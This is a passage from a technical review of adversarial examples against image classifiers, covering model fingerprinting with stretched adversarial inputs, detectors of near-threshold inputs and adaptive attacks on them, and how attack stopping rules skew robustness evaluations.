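IPGuard's users have to find a good k by trial and error. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the distance instead. Its method, AnaFP, uses the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0 to find the shortest perturbation δ that changes the label of a clean image x. It then continues in the same direction to x + τδ, where the stretch factor τ is greater than 1.

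The lower limit on τ comes from robustness. The stretched input lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the margin rises along δ at the full rate c, the norm of the margin's gradient at the boundary. If the margin is locally linear, the stretched input has a margin of about

c(τ − 1)‖δ‖

Now suppose an alteration can shift each logit at this input by up to ε. In the worst case, the target's logit falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the margin shrinks by 2ε. The label survives if the margin was larger than that:

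τ > 1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖)

The upper limit comes from uniqueness. Suppose every independent model prefers the original label at the clean image by a margin of at least m, and its vector of logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. The stretched input is τ‖δ‖ from the clean image, so no logit has changed by more than Lτ‖δ‖, and the gap between two logits has shrunk by at most twice that. The independent models keep the original label if

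τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

In the linear example, c = 4 and ‖δ‖ = 0.5. Setting ε = 0.5 requires τ to exceed 1.5, and setting m = 6 and L = 3 requires it to stay below 2. The input can therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.5 past the boundary, with a margin between 1 and 2 and a target probability between 0.73 and 0.88.

Stopping at the first crossing gives τ = 1.02, which is too shallow. A confidence cutoff of 0.9 gives τ = 2.1, which is slightly too deep to guarantee that independent models keep the original label. If the change to the model can shift the logits by 1.2, τ must exceed 2.2, so no value satisfies both limits.

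The upper limit is stricter than necessary. Because L applies to the whole vector of logits, the gap between any two of them can change by at most √2·L per unit of distance, not 2L. Replacing 2L with √2·L raises the upper limit in the example from 2 to 2.83, so some values would work even with ε = 1.2.

### What applies to any adversarial input

The uniqueness limit matters only to someone who needs the input to fail on other models, and ordinary attackers are usually happy if it transfers. The robustness argument applies to adversarial inputs from any attack on any classifier, linear or not. If an input's logit margin is greater than 2ε, no change to the model that shifts each logit by at most ε can remove the target label.

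A confidence cutoff therefore guarantees a tolerance of half the margin. The first-crossing input in the linear example has a margin of 0.04, so it tolerates shifts of up to 0.02 in each logit. A cutoff of 0.9 guarantees a tolerance of about 1.1, and a cutoff of 0.99 guarantees about 2.3. Converting the required margin into a distance of 2ε/c past the boundary, however, assumes local linearity.

Yang and colleagues' proof compares the target class only with the original class. A third class may score higher than the original, so the proof doesn't rule out an altered copy of the model assigning the input to that class.

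An input can also survive much larger shifts than this condition allows. Adding 3 to every logit gives ε = 3 but leaves every label the same. Failures come from uneven shifts between the target's logit and a rival's.

In practice, ε is unknown and varies between inputs. Fine-tuning may barely change a model's outputs on clean images but change them much more on adversarial ones. A fixed κ also offers less protection in a network with larger logits, because the same relative change to the last layer shifts them more.

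### From worst cases to estimates

Nobody can measure ε, m and L over every possible model, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six altered copies, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and six independently trained models. They estimate L by comparing each independent model's logits at the clean image and at the boundary point, and they assume that the same rate holds at the stretched input.

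The shift ε also depends on where the input ends up, so the lower limit on τ depends on τ itself. AnaFP tries 500 values between 1 and the upper limit, discards those below their lower limit, and picks the remaining value that is farthest from its nearer limit. In the linear example with ε fixed at 0.5, this gives τ = 1.75. If no value works, AnaFP discards the image.

AnaFP discarded every image when its estimates were close to the worst case, so Yang and colleagues use quantiles. For CIFAR-10, they set m to the median of the independent models' margins and L to the median of their rates of change, but keep the largest observed shift for ε. About half of the six independent models can then have a smaller margin than the formula assumes. The guarantee no longer holds, because the resulting inputs satisfy only an estimate of the limits.

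### How well the limits work in practice

Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on 120 altered copies and 120 independent models that they hadn't used for the estimates. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing gives 0.5. AnaFP reached 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on handwritten digits and 0.926 on a dataset of protein structures. The best competing method on each dataset reached between 0.850 and 0.906.

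The CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the alteration:

| Alteration | AnaFP | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.616 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.671 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.596 |

IPGuard did much worse here than in Cao and colleagues' own tests, where it separated every fine-tuned copy from every independent model. The choice of k could explain this, and so could heavier fine-tuning, since Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 copies for another 200 passes through the data. AnaFP's lead over IPGuard is therefore weak evidence that calculated distances beat a well-chosen k.

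The quantiles control how many inputs AnaFP accepts. These are the results on CIFAR-10, from strict to loose:

| Quantile for m / for L | Accepted inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The 11 inputs that passed the strictest workable setting gave the worst result. In a set this small, a few accidental matches can change the matching rate a lot, which may outweigh the benefit of better inputs. Comparing equal numbers of inputs from each setting would separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

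The number of usable inputs also depended on the starting image. Clean images with a margin below 2.5 on the owner's model produced none, those with margins between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those with larger margins produced 57. This fits the formula, because independent models tend to be confident about the same easy images, and a larger m raises the upper limit. In the linear example, lowering m from 6 to 4 reduces the upper limit to 1.33, which is below the lower limit of 1.5.

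Yang and colleagues also varied how AnaFP chooses τ. Picking the acceptable value closest to either limit lowered the AUC only slightly. Stretching every input until the top two probabilities differed by a fixed amount, which is a kind of confidence cutoff, did worse than this but better than setting τ to one limit without checking the other. The fixed cutoff also kept images that AnaFP would have discarded. Since the position between the limits made little difference, much of AnaFP's advantage may come from discarding unsuitable images.

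### More margin at the same confidence

In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for a larger margin near the point where all the decision boundaries meet. They optimise each input so that the target class has a chosen probability and the other classes share the rest equally. An equal split gives the largest possible margin for that probability.

Geng and colleagues say that this increases the margin without placing the input deep inside the target region. The probabilities alone can't show that, because the distance to the boundary also depends on how quickly the logits change as the input moves. IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.893 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.675 for IPGuard. But IrisFP also groups inputs into sets of five and keeps the sets that best separate known copies from known independent models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

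### Why distilled copies are harder to recognise

Fine-tuning and pruning start from the stolen weights, while distillation usually trains a new network from random weights. The derivation of AnaFP's limits shows why this is a problem. If the owner's model gives an input the target label with margin M and an independent model gives it the original label, the gap between those two logits differs by more than M between the models, so at least one of the logits differs by more than M/2. If distillation can shift logits as much as independent training does, 2ε exceeds M and no input can satisfy both requirements.

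AnaFP's figures are consistent with this. At one threshold, it recognised 80 per cent of distilled CIFAR-10 copies but also wrongly flagged 22 per cent of independent models as copies. On CIFAR-100, its AUC for distilled copies was only 0.596. Geng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.927 for IrisFP on distilled CIFAR-100 copies, though the two groups tested different copies.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch on labels from the owner's model. These copies gave IPGuard's inputs the target label 17.6 per cent of the time, and independent models did so 16.3 per cent of the time, so the inputs hardly distinguished copies from independent models.

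In their own method, Lukas and colleagues search for a better direction. They train 18 copies on labels from the owner's model and 18 independent networks on the true labels, then optimise each input so that the copies give it the target label and the independent networks don't. On ten new copies and ten new independent networks, these inputs separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 compared with 0.63 for IPGuard.

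A larger perturbation still made the inputs less specific to one model. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, the inputs got the target label in 85 per cent of attempts with copies and 42 per cent with independent networks. With a limit of 0.15, these rates rose to 98 and 75 per cent.

A thief can defeat this method by adversarially training a new network on the owner's labels. Such copies gave the target label to only 15 per cent of inputs with a limit of 0.025. AnaFP's inputs did well against adversarial training, but in those tests the thief started from the stolen weights.

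## Can a defender detect or correct near-threshold inputs?

A small disturbance can change the label of a near-threshold adversarial input, while most clean inputs should keep theirs. A defender can therefore disturb each incoming input slightly and reject those whose label changes too easily, without needing the clean original.

In the linear example, the clean input has a margin of −2 and the first-crossing input has a margin of 0.04. Suppose the defender attacks every input with gradient sign steps of 0.01 per pixel, each of which moves the margin by 0.16. The clean input changes label after 13 steps and the first-crossing input after one. But an attacker who used a confidence cutoff of 0.9 submits an input with a margin of 2.20, which takes 14 steps, so the defender can't use this test to distinguish it from a clean one.

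### Attacking the input a second time

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference in real networks using the CLEVER score, which samples gradients around an input to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change its label. On handwritten digits, clean images scored 3.56 on average. Images from the Carlini and Wagner attack scored 0.0004, almost 9,000 times less.

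Computing one CLEVER score can take 19 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image, so the detector uses a faster measure. It attacks the input and counts the iterations until the label changes. The defender runs the same attack on clean images beforehand, fits a normal distribution to the counts, and rejects any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. This should reject about 10 per cent of clean inputs. The defender doesn't need any adversarial inputs to set it up.

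The table compares the two measures on a CIFAR-10 network, with the basic iterative method as the second attack. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input changes label in fewer iterations than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Inputs | Mean CLEVER score | AUC of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.274 | 0.712 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.033 | 0.864 |
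| JSMA | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0005 | 0.998 |

The second attack detects adversarial images more reliably when they lie closer to the boundary. The fast gradient sign images were nearly as hard to change as clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low AUC for these images to the network, which was only 80.3 per cent accurate, so its clean images were easy to attack too. On a better CIFAR-10 network, the AUC for fast gradient sign rose to 0.899, but the AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack fell to 0.918, so the network's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The attack implementations also differed between the two experiments.

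On ImageNet, the detector needed an average of one query for an adversarial image and four for a clean one. It caught 95.2 per cent of adversarial images and wrongly rejected 10.4 per cent of clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a system that mostly receives clean images. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than one in a hundred rejected images would be adversarial.

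### Correcting the label by majority vote

After a defender rejects an image, somebody still has to decide what it shows, which is impractical in a self-driving car. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, therefore tried to recover the correct label. They started with one image of a zero and used Carlini and Wagner's attacks to turn it into each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 random points around each adversarial image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the classifier labeled the majority of these points as zero.

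Cao and Gong's defence classifies random points in a region around each input and returns the most common label. A small region around an adversarial input may lie entirely in the target class, while a large one around a clean input may include too many other classes. They therefore use the largest region that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean validation images. Against this defence, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on digits and less than 7 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 per cent on the undefended networks.

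This result points to narrow target regions or curved boundaries, as do the noise survival rates below one half. Closeness to the boundary can't explain it alone. If the boundary were flat, most points in a symmetrical region around an input just past it would keep the attacker's label, as would most noisy copies, and the vote would confirm that label. On digits, the limits on pixel values may also contribute. Most pixels are close to black or white, so random changes can move them in only one direction, which makes the region asymmetrical.

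Detection doesn't depend on curvature in the same way, because a label that changes almost half the time under noise is enough to distinguish an input from a clean one.

Cao and Gong also tested an attacker who knows about the vote and extends the perturbation in the same direction. On digits, doubling its length raised the success rate to 64 per cent, the highest they found. In the linear example, doubling would put the first-crossing input 0.52 past the boundary, almost as far as a cutoff of 0.9 does. An attacker might find a better direction by optimising the average loss over random points in the region, so the highest achievable success rate may be above 64 per cent.

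### What if the attacker asks for more margin?

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows how the defender trained it but has to build a copy, and one who knows all its parameters. Six of the detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the least informed attacker, and all ten failed against the best informed one.

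Two of the detectors rely on adversarial inputs being fragile. One blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. On digits, blurring undid 80 per cent of the attacks with κ = 0. Surviving the blur through extra margin alone required a perturbation about three times as large. But when Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the first layer of the network and attacked the combination, the perturbations were no larger than those needed without the blur. Changing the direction of the perturbation therefore evaded the blur with a much smaller perturbation than adding margin did.

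The other detector uses dropout, which switches off random units in the network. It runs the network 30 times with different units off and rejects the input if the outputs vary too much. It caught 75 per cent of the attacks not designed to fool it on digits and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. The first attack designed to fool it failed, as the detector still caught 60 per cent of the inputs. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a loss that was hard to optimise. They replaced it with one that favours the target label under many random dropout settings at once, and the attack then succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

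Dropout did force the attack to use larger perturbations, which grew on average from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits, where they were becoming visible, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken. The failure of the first attempt is also a reason to be cautious about later studies, since a single unsuccessful attack on a detector may be due more to the attack's loss function than to the detector's strength.

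Zhao and colleagues tested higher margins against their own detector. These are their results on digits for different values of κ:

| κ | CLEVER score | Iterations to change the label | Perturbation (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 10.4 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 20.3 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 31.3 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 42.6 | 2.53 |

Raising κ from 0 to 8 made the perturbation about 50 per cent longer, but the second attack needed over 40 times as many iterations. In a separate test, the detector caught every adversarial digit up to κ = 15 and about 97 per cent at κ = 20, the highest value tested.

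That range may have been slightly too short. The count rises by about 5.4 iterations per unit of κ, and the rejection threshold was 122 in another of their experiments on digits. At that rate, a typical adversarial input would reach the threshold at a κ of about 23, though this estimate is rough because the two experiments may have used different networks. The attacker could have raised κ further, because the perturbation at κ = 20 was only about twice as long as at κ = 0, well within the limit of 8.4 that Zhao and colleagues allowed.

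They propose covering this gap with another defence that works best against large perturbations. One candidate is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, which flags any input it reproduces badly. It missed 21 per cent of adversarial digits at κ = 0 but none at κ = 20, and the two detectors together caught them all. However, the attack only raised the margin and wasn't designed to fool the autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in separate 2017 work that this autoencoder defence isn't robust.

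The detector is more convincing when combined with adversarial training. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an L2 limit of 1.6, 72 per cent of attacks with κ = 0 changed the label, and the detector caught all of them. Raising κ to 10 would have helped the attacker evade the detector, but only 21 per cent of attacks could reach that margin within the limit, and none could reach 15. With both defences, at most 3 per cent of attacks succeeded at any κ. Adversarial training made large margins harder to reach, so the detector faced fewer inputs far past the decision boundary. An attack that chose its direction to slow down the second attack might still do better than one that only raises κ.

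### Too little margin and too much

An attacker who adds margin to survive noise may end up deeper in the target region than clean images usually lie in their own regions. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector that treats both extremes as suspicious. An input has to meet two conditions:

1. Its class probabilities change little when the defender adds Gaussian noise.
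2. An attack on it needs only a few gradient steps to change its label, both towards a randomly chosen class and towards any other class.

The second condition is the reverse of the test in *Attack as Defense*, which rejects inputs that change label in too few steps. Both tests can be reasonable because they measure different distances. Zhao and colleagues' second attack accepts any change of label, so a near-threshold input usually only has to return to its original class. Yu and colleagues also measure the steps to a random class. On their ImageNet network, clean images and ordinary adversarial images both needed very few steps, so that count alone couldn't separate them.

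Noise separated adversarial images from clean ones as long as the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. Yu and colleagues then attacked 1,000 photographs with a loss that also penalised any change in the probabilities under noise. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images were as stable under noise as clean ones. They then also moved further from the boundaries with other classes, and by step 400 most needed clearly more steps than clean images to reach a random class.

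High confidence could make an adversarial input easier to detect with the first condition, because noise can change the target's probability by a larger amount when that probability is close to 1. Yu and colleagues therefore designed the attack to match the clean image's probabilities, with those of the correct class and the target swapped.

Against attacks designed to meet both conditions, the detector caught at least 49 per cent of adversarial images while rejecting 20 per cent of clean ones. Earlier detectors caught none in the same setting, but rejecting images at random at the same rate would have caught 20 per cent. Even if the reported figure holds, about half the adversarial images could get through.

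Tramèr and co-authors re-examined the detector in 2020 and found adversarial inputs that met both conditions. The conflict Yu and colleagues had observed between the conditions came from the attacks they tried, and a better search could avoid it.

The linear example shows why the conditions needn't conflict. Suppose the first condition requires 99 per cent of noisy copies to keep their label at σ = 0.1, and the second allows two sign steps of 0.1 per pixel. An input must then lie between 0.23 and 0.8 from the boundary, where the lower limit comes from the formula Φ(d/σ). The clean input, at a distance of 0.5, meets both conditions, as does an adversarial input at 0.55 made with a cutoff of 0.9. The acceptable range widens with more pixels because the distance covered by a sign step grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the minimum distance set by the noise stays the same.

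### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier than classifying altered inputs correctly. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier robust up to half that distance, if computing time doesn't matter.

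He calls a detector robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for any other input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

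Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search covers only inputs within another ε/2 of the attacked image, so each is at most ε from the clean one. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so any input it accepts has the correct label. The search always finds an accepted input, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

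The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. It rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 has a different label, which is an exact version of the fragility test. In the linear example, the clean input is 0.5 from the boundary. A detector that rejects everything within 0.49 of the boundary still accepts the clean input, and the attacker now has to move it 0.99 instead of just over 0.5. A rejection distance above 0.5 would exclude the clean input too. A fragility test can therefore almost double the distance an attacker has to cover, but the original distance depends on the classifier. The test also rejects every clean image too close to a boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

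Both constructions require a complete search around the input, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr's result therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. He considers this unlikely to help much, because the evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did.

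The theorem is most useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. In 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data kept about 79 per cent accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A claim of 90 per cent for a detector at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90 per cent at 4/255, which would be a large advance. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. This doesn't prove the claims wrong, but later studies completely broke many of these detectors.

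All of this concerns attackers who look for the detector's weaknesses. A detector can still catch nearly every attack by someone who doesn't know the detector exists, and researchers tested two recent detectors against attacks of this kind.

### Two recent detectors

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, add random noise to an input and measure how much each neuron's output changes. The average change was larger for adversarial images than for clean ones, but the two groups overlapped. They therefore train a small network on all the individual changes to tell clean images from adversarial ones.

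Pu and colleagues tested five attacks at the default settings of the Foolbox library. On a CIFAR-10 network, a detector trained only on fast gradient sign images had an AUC between 0.991 and 0.999 for four of the attacks and 0.893 for JSMA. They attribute the lower figure to JSMA changing a few pixels a lot, while their noise changes every pixel a little. *Attack as Defense* did better on JSMA, with 0.989, but worse on fast gradient sign, with 0.900.

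The high score on fast gradient sign is surprising for a fragility test, since that attack often ends well past the boundary. The small network may have learned to recognise changes typical of these attacks instead of closeness to the boundary. That would help against familiar attacks, but might not help against an attacker who knows about the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, one detector that was also trained on adversarial examples caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time with perturbations only 10 per cent longer.

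Pu and colleagues report no results for different margins or for attacks designed to fool their detector, although they note in their introduction that such attacks have defeated similar methods. They also applied the detector to speaker recognition, where its AUC was between 0.943 and 0.997, but again they did not vary the margin or tell the attacker about the detector.

The second detector is for medical scans. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three types of network to separate healthy from diseased cases in chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Their detector adds Gaussian noise to a scan eight times and takes the median change in the network's score. It flags the scan if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean scans.

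With noise of σ = 0.03, the detector caught 94.8 per cent of adversarial scans on average and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of clean ones. Average detection rates for the four attacks ranged from 93.1 per cent for fast gradient sign to 95.6 per cent for PGD. The lowest single rate was 81.7 per cent, for fast gradient sign on retinal photographs.

The attacks stopped as soon as the class changed, and DeepFool went only 2 per cent further, so the scans were mostly near-threshold inputs, the easiest kind for a noise test to catch. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also left out failed attacks and scans that the network had misclassified before any attack. In the case they examined most closely, noise almost always moved the scores of adversarial scans back towards the original class, which again suggests curved boundaries.

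The best noise level also depended on the attack. It was σ = 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other attacks, depending on the network and the type of scan. A hospital would have to choose the level without knowing which attack to expect.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an attack adapted to their detector, because attacks that resist noise are difficult to make. They didn't test this claim, and Yu and colleagues, as well as Carlini and Wagner, designed attacks to withstand randomness, which contradicts it. A first test would be to run the same attacks to a series of larger margins and measure how quickly the detection rate falls.

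## How does the stopping rule affect robustness scores and robust training?

Researchers usually score a classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of images on which attacks within a fixed budget fail. One successful attack is enough to count an image against the classifier, so stopping at the first success doesn't change the score. Abandoning a failed search when PGD starts to cycle doesn't change it either.

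The same stopping rule can badly distort the score of a defence that alters inputs or rejects uncertain ones, because the adversarial input must then still work after being altered or avoid being rejected.

### Asking for the smallest winning margin

In a targeted attack, any positive logit margin is enough for this kind of count. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, built a loss on this fact, the Minimal Difference (MD) loss:

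Σ_{i≠t} max(0, Z_i + δ − Z_t)

Here δ = 10⁻¹⁵ breaks ties. Each non-target class whose logit is at least as high as the target's adds to the loss, and the others add essentially nothing. The loss reaches zero once the target has the highest logit, so minimizing it doesn't push the input further into the target class's region.

The MD loss also fixes a weakness in Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which depends only on the strongest rival class. Suppose the target's logit is 1.0 and three rivals have logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5. A step that reduces the margin loss lowers the 3.0 but may raise the 2.9, and the next step may do the reverse. Lin and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which two classes alternated as the highest-scoring class until the attack ran out of steps. The MD loss lowers both leading rivals at once and is unaffected by the third, whose logit is already below the target's.

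They tested the losses in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against adversarially trained networks. After each step, they rounded a copy of the image to whole pixel levels and stopped if the network gave the copy the target label. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, Auto-PGD found on average 0.6 to 4.5 per cent more adversarial examples with the MD loss than with the best of three established losses, depending on the network.

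No single loss found every adversarial example. Against one of the networks, the MD loss succeeded on an average of 234 images out of 10,000 that cross-entropy missed, while cross-entropy succeeded on 124 that the MD loss missed. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one and can be several percentage points too high. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked the same networks with different losses. On one network for small photographs, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 37.4 per cent. A loss that divides the margin by the spread of the leading logits gave 32.5 per cent, and a targeted version that tries several classes gave 31.3 per cent but took five times as long. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the ratio loss gave 31.4 per cent without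 the extra time.

### Near-threshold inputs flatter some defences

An invented example shows how much the attack's margin can matter. A defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to every input before a linear model classifies it. The model's margin rises by 4 per unit of distance from the decision boundary. There are 100 clean images, 25 each at distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 from the boundary. The attacker may move each image by up to 1.5. An attack that can't reach its requested margin counts as a failure. The defence's score is the share of images that don't end up with the target label.

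| Requested margin | Distance past the boundary | Images that reach it | Attacks that survive the noise | Defence's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 100 | 51 | 49% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 84 | 16% |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 75 | 73 | 27% |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| As much as the budget allows | 0.3 to 1.2 | 100 | 95 | 5% |

Without the noise, the model gives every image the target label. An evaluator who stops each attack at its first success would conclude that the noise protects half the images, when it protects about one in twenty. Requesting a very large margin is just as misleading, because the attack then fails on images where it would have succeeded with a smaller margin. The evaluator should use the whole budget on each image, or try several margins and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

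Attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary also make confidence thresholds look more effective than they are, along with some of the detectors in the previous section, which did much worse once attackers required a larger margin.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines a published defence with this problem. The defence compresses every image with JPEG before classifying it, and its designers tested it with DeepFool images made on the network without compression. In a re-run of that test, robust accuracy was 74 per cent. Pintor and colleagues blame the attack's weakness on DeepFool, which doesn't try to maximise confidence. When they used PGD to raise confidence and approximated the gradient through the compression, robust accuracy fell to 1 per cent.

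The repair changed the attack's direction as well as the confidence it reached. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy also raises confidence, but it ignored the compression and left robust accuracy at 51 per cent. Extra confidence may therefore account for some of the fall in robust accuracy, but most of the fall probably came from taking the compression into account.

### Searches that end too early or return the wrong input

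Stopping at the first success is safe only if the attack has searched long enough and returns the success it found. Pintor and colleagues describe six ways in which gradient attacks fail, with an automatic check for each. Two of the checks concern the end of the search:

- **Silent success.** The last iterate isn't adversarial, but an earlier one was. The PGD code in four common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last iterate regardless.
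- **Incomplete optimisation.** The best loss so far still improved during the last ten steps by at least 1 per cent of its total range, so more steps would probably help.

They repeated the original evaluations of several defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks:

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Robust accuracy before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only its strongest activations | Noisy gradients, last iterate returned, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
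| Random changes to the image | Noisy gradients, last iterate returned, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| One part of Yu and colleagues' two-condition detector | Too few steps, very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
| Network with an extra class for attacks | Too few steps, search stuck in the extra class | 75% | 3% |

Most of the repairs changed several things at once, but the ensemble result isolates the effect of stopping too early, because only the number of steps changed, from 10 to 100.

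The number of silent successes gives an estimate of the effect of returning the wrong iterate. The first defence had 23 among the 100 images, so keeping the successful iterate would alone have cut robust accuracy from 67 to about 44 per cent. The random changes had 33, about as many as the 32 images on which the attack had apparently failed. Some of those 33 may have been luck, because when a defence is random, a near-threshold input can get the wrong label once and the correct one the next time. An evaluator should therefore classify such an input repeatedly before counting it as a success.

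Another check removes the limit on the perturbation. An attack with no limit could turn the image into a picture of another class, so if it still fails, the problem is in the search. A network by Stutz and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 90 per cent when measured with Auto-PGD, but the attack failed this check on all ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues point out that passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

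### Comparing attack implementations

The choice of implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its program sits between the attack and the model, records every query, and keeps the best adversarial input even if the attack's own code would return a different one. This makes the comparison fairer, but running the same library directly may give worse results.

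They score each attack by how close its perturbations are to the smallest that any of the attacks found. Let a be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks bring its accuracy to zero. Let A be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget for one attack, from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area for all attacks combined. Then

optimality = (a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

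An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known perturbation on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. Suppose a model labels three images correctly and the shortest known perturbations for them have lengths 1, 2 and 3. An attack that overshoots each length by 20 per cent finds perturbations of length 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. Each area is the average length after capping every length at ε₀ = 3, so A* = 2 for the shortest known perturbations and A = 2.2 for the attack. The attack's optimality is (3 − 2.2) / (3 − 2), or 0.8.

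The score therefore penalises any depth past the boundary. This suits measuring the distance to the boundary, but it could rank attacks in the wrong order for testing a noise or compression defence. Cinà and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, so the ranking may not hold for targeted ones.

DDN, which crosses the boundary back and forth, ranked first for L2 perturbations on both datasets, with average scores of 92.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 98.6 per cent on ImageNet. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent, but the ART library's version scored only about 26 per cent. ART restarts the attack from five random points by default, while the original uses one, and the extra restarts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets.

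Stopping early had mixed results. The VFGA attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, was by far the fastest of the leading attacks of its kind because it stops at the first success. But its success rate fell from 94.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 63.6 per cent on ImageNet.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. One attack crashes if some of its starting images aren't misclassified, the DeepFool code in Torchattacks can look for a class that doesn't exist, and Foolbox's version of FMN for counting changed pixels can crash while limiting the perturbation. An evaluator can see that something is wrong when an attack crashes, but the difference in ART's restarts produced only a worse score.

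### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training attacks each image during every training step, so the stopping rule determines which inputs the network learns from. The standard method runs PGD for a fixed number of steps, often ten, to move each image away from its correct class.

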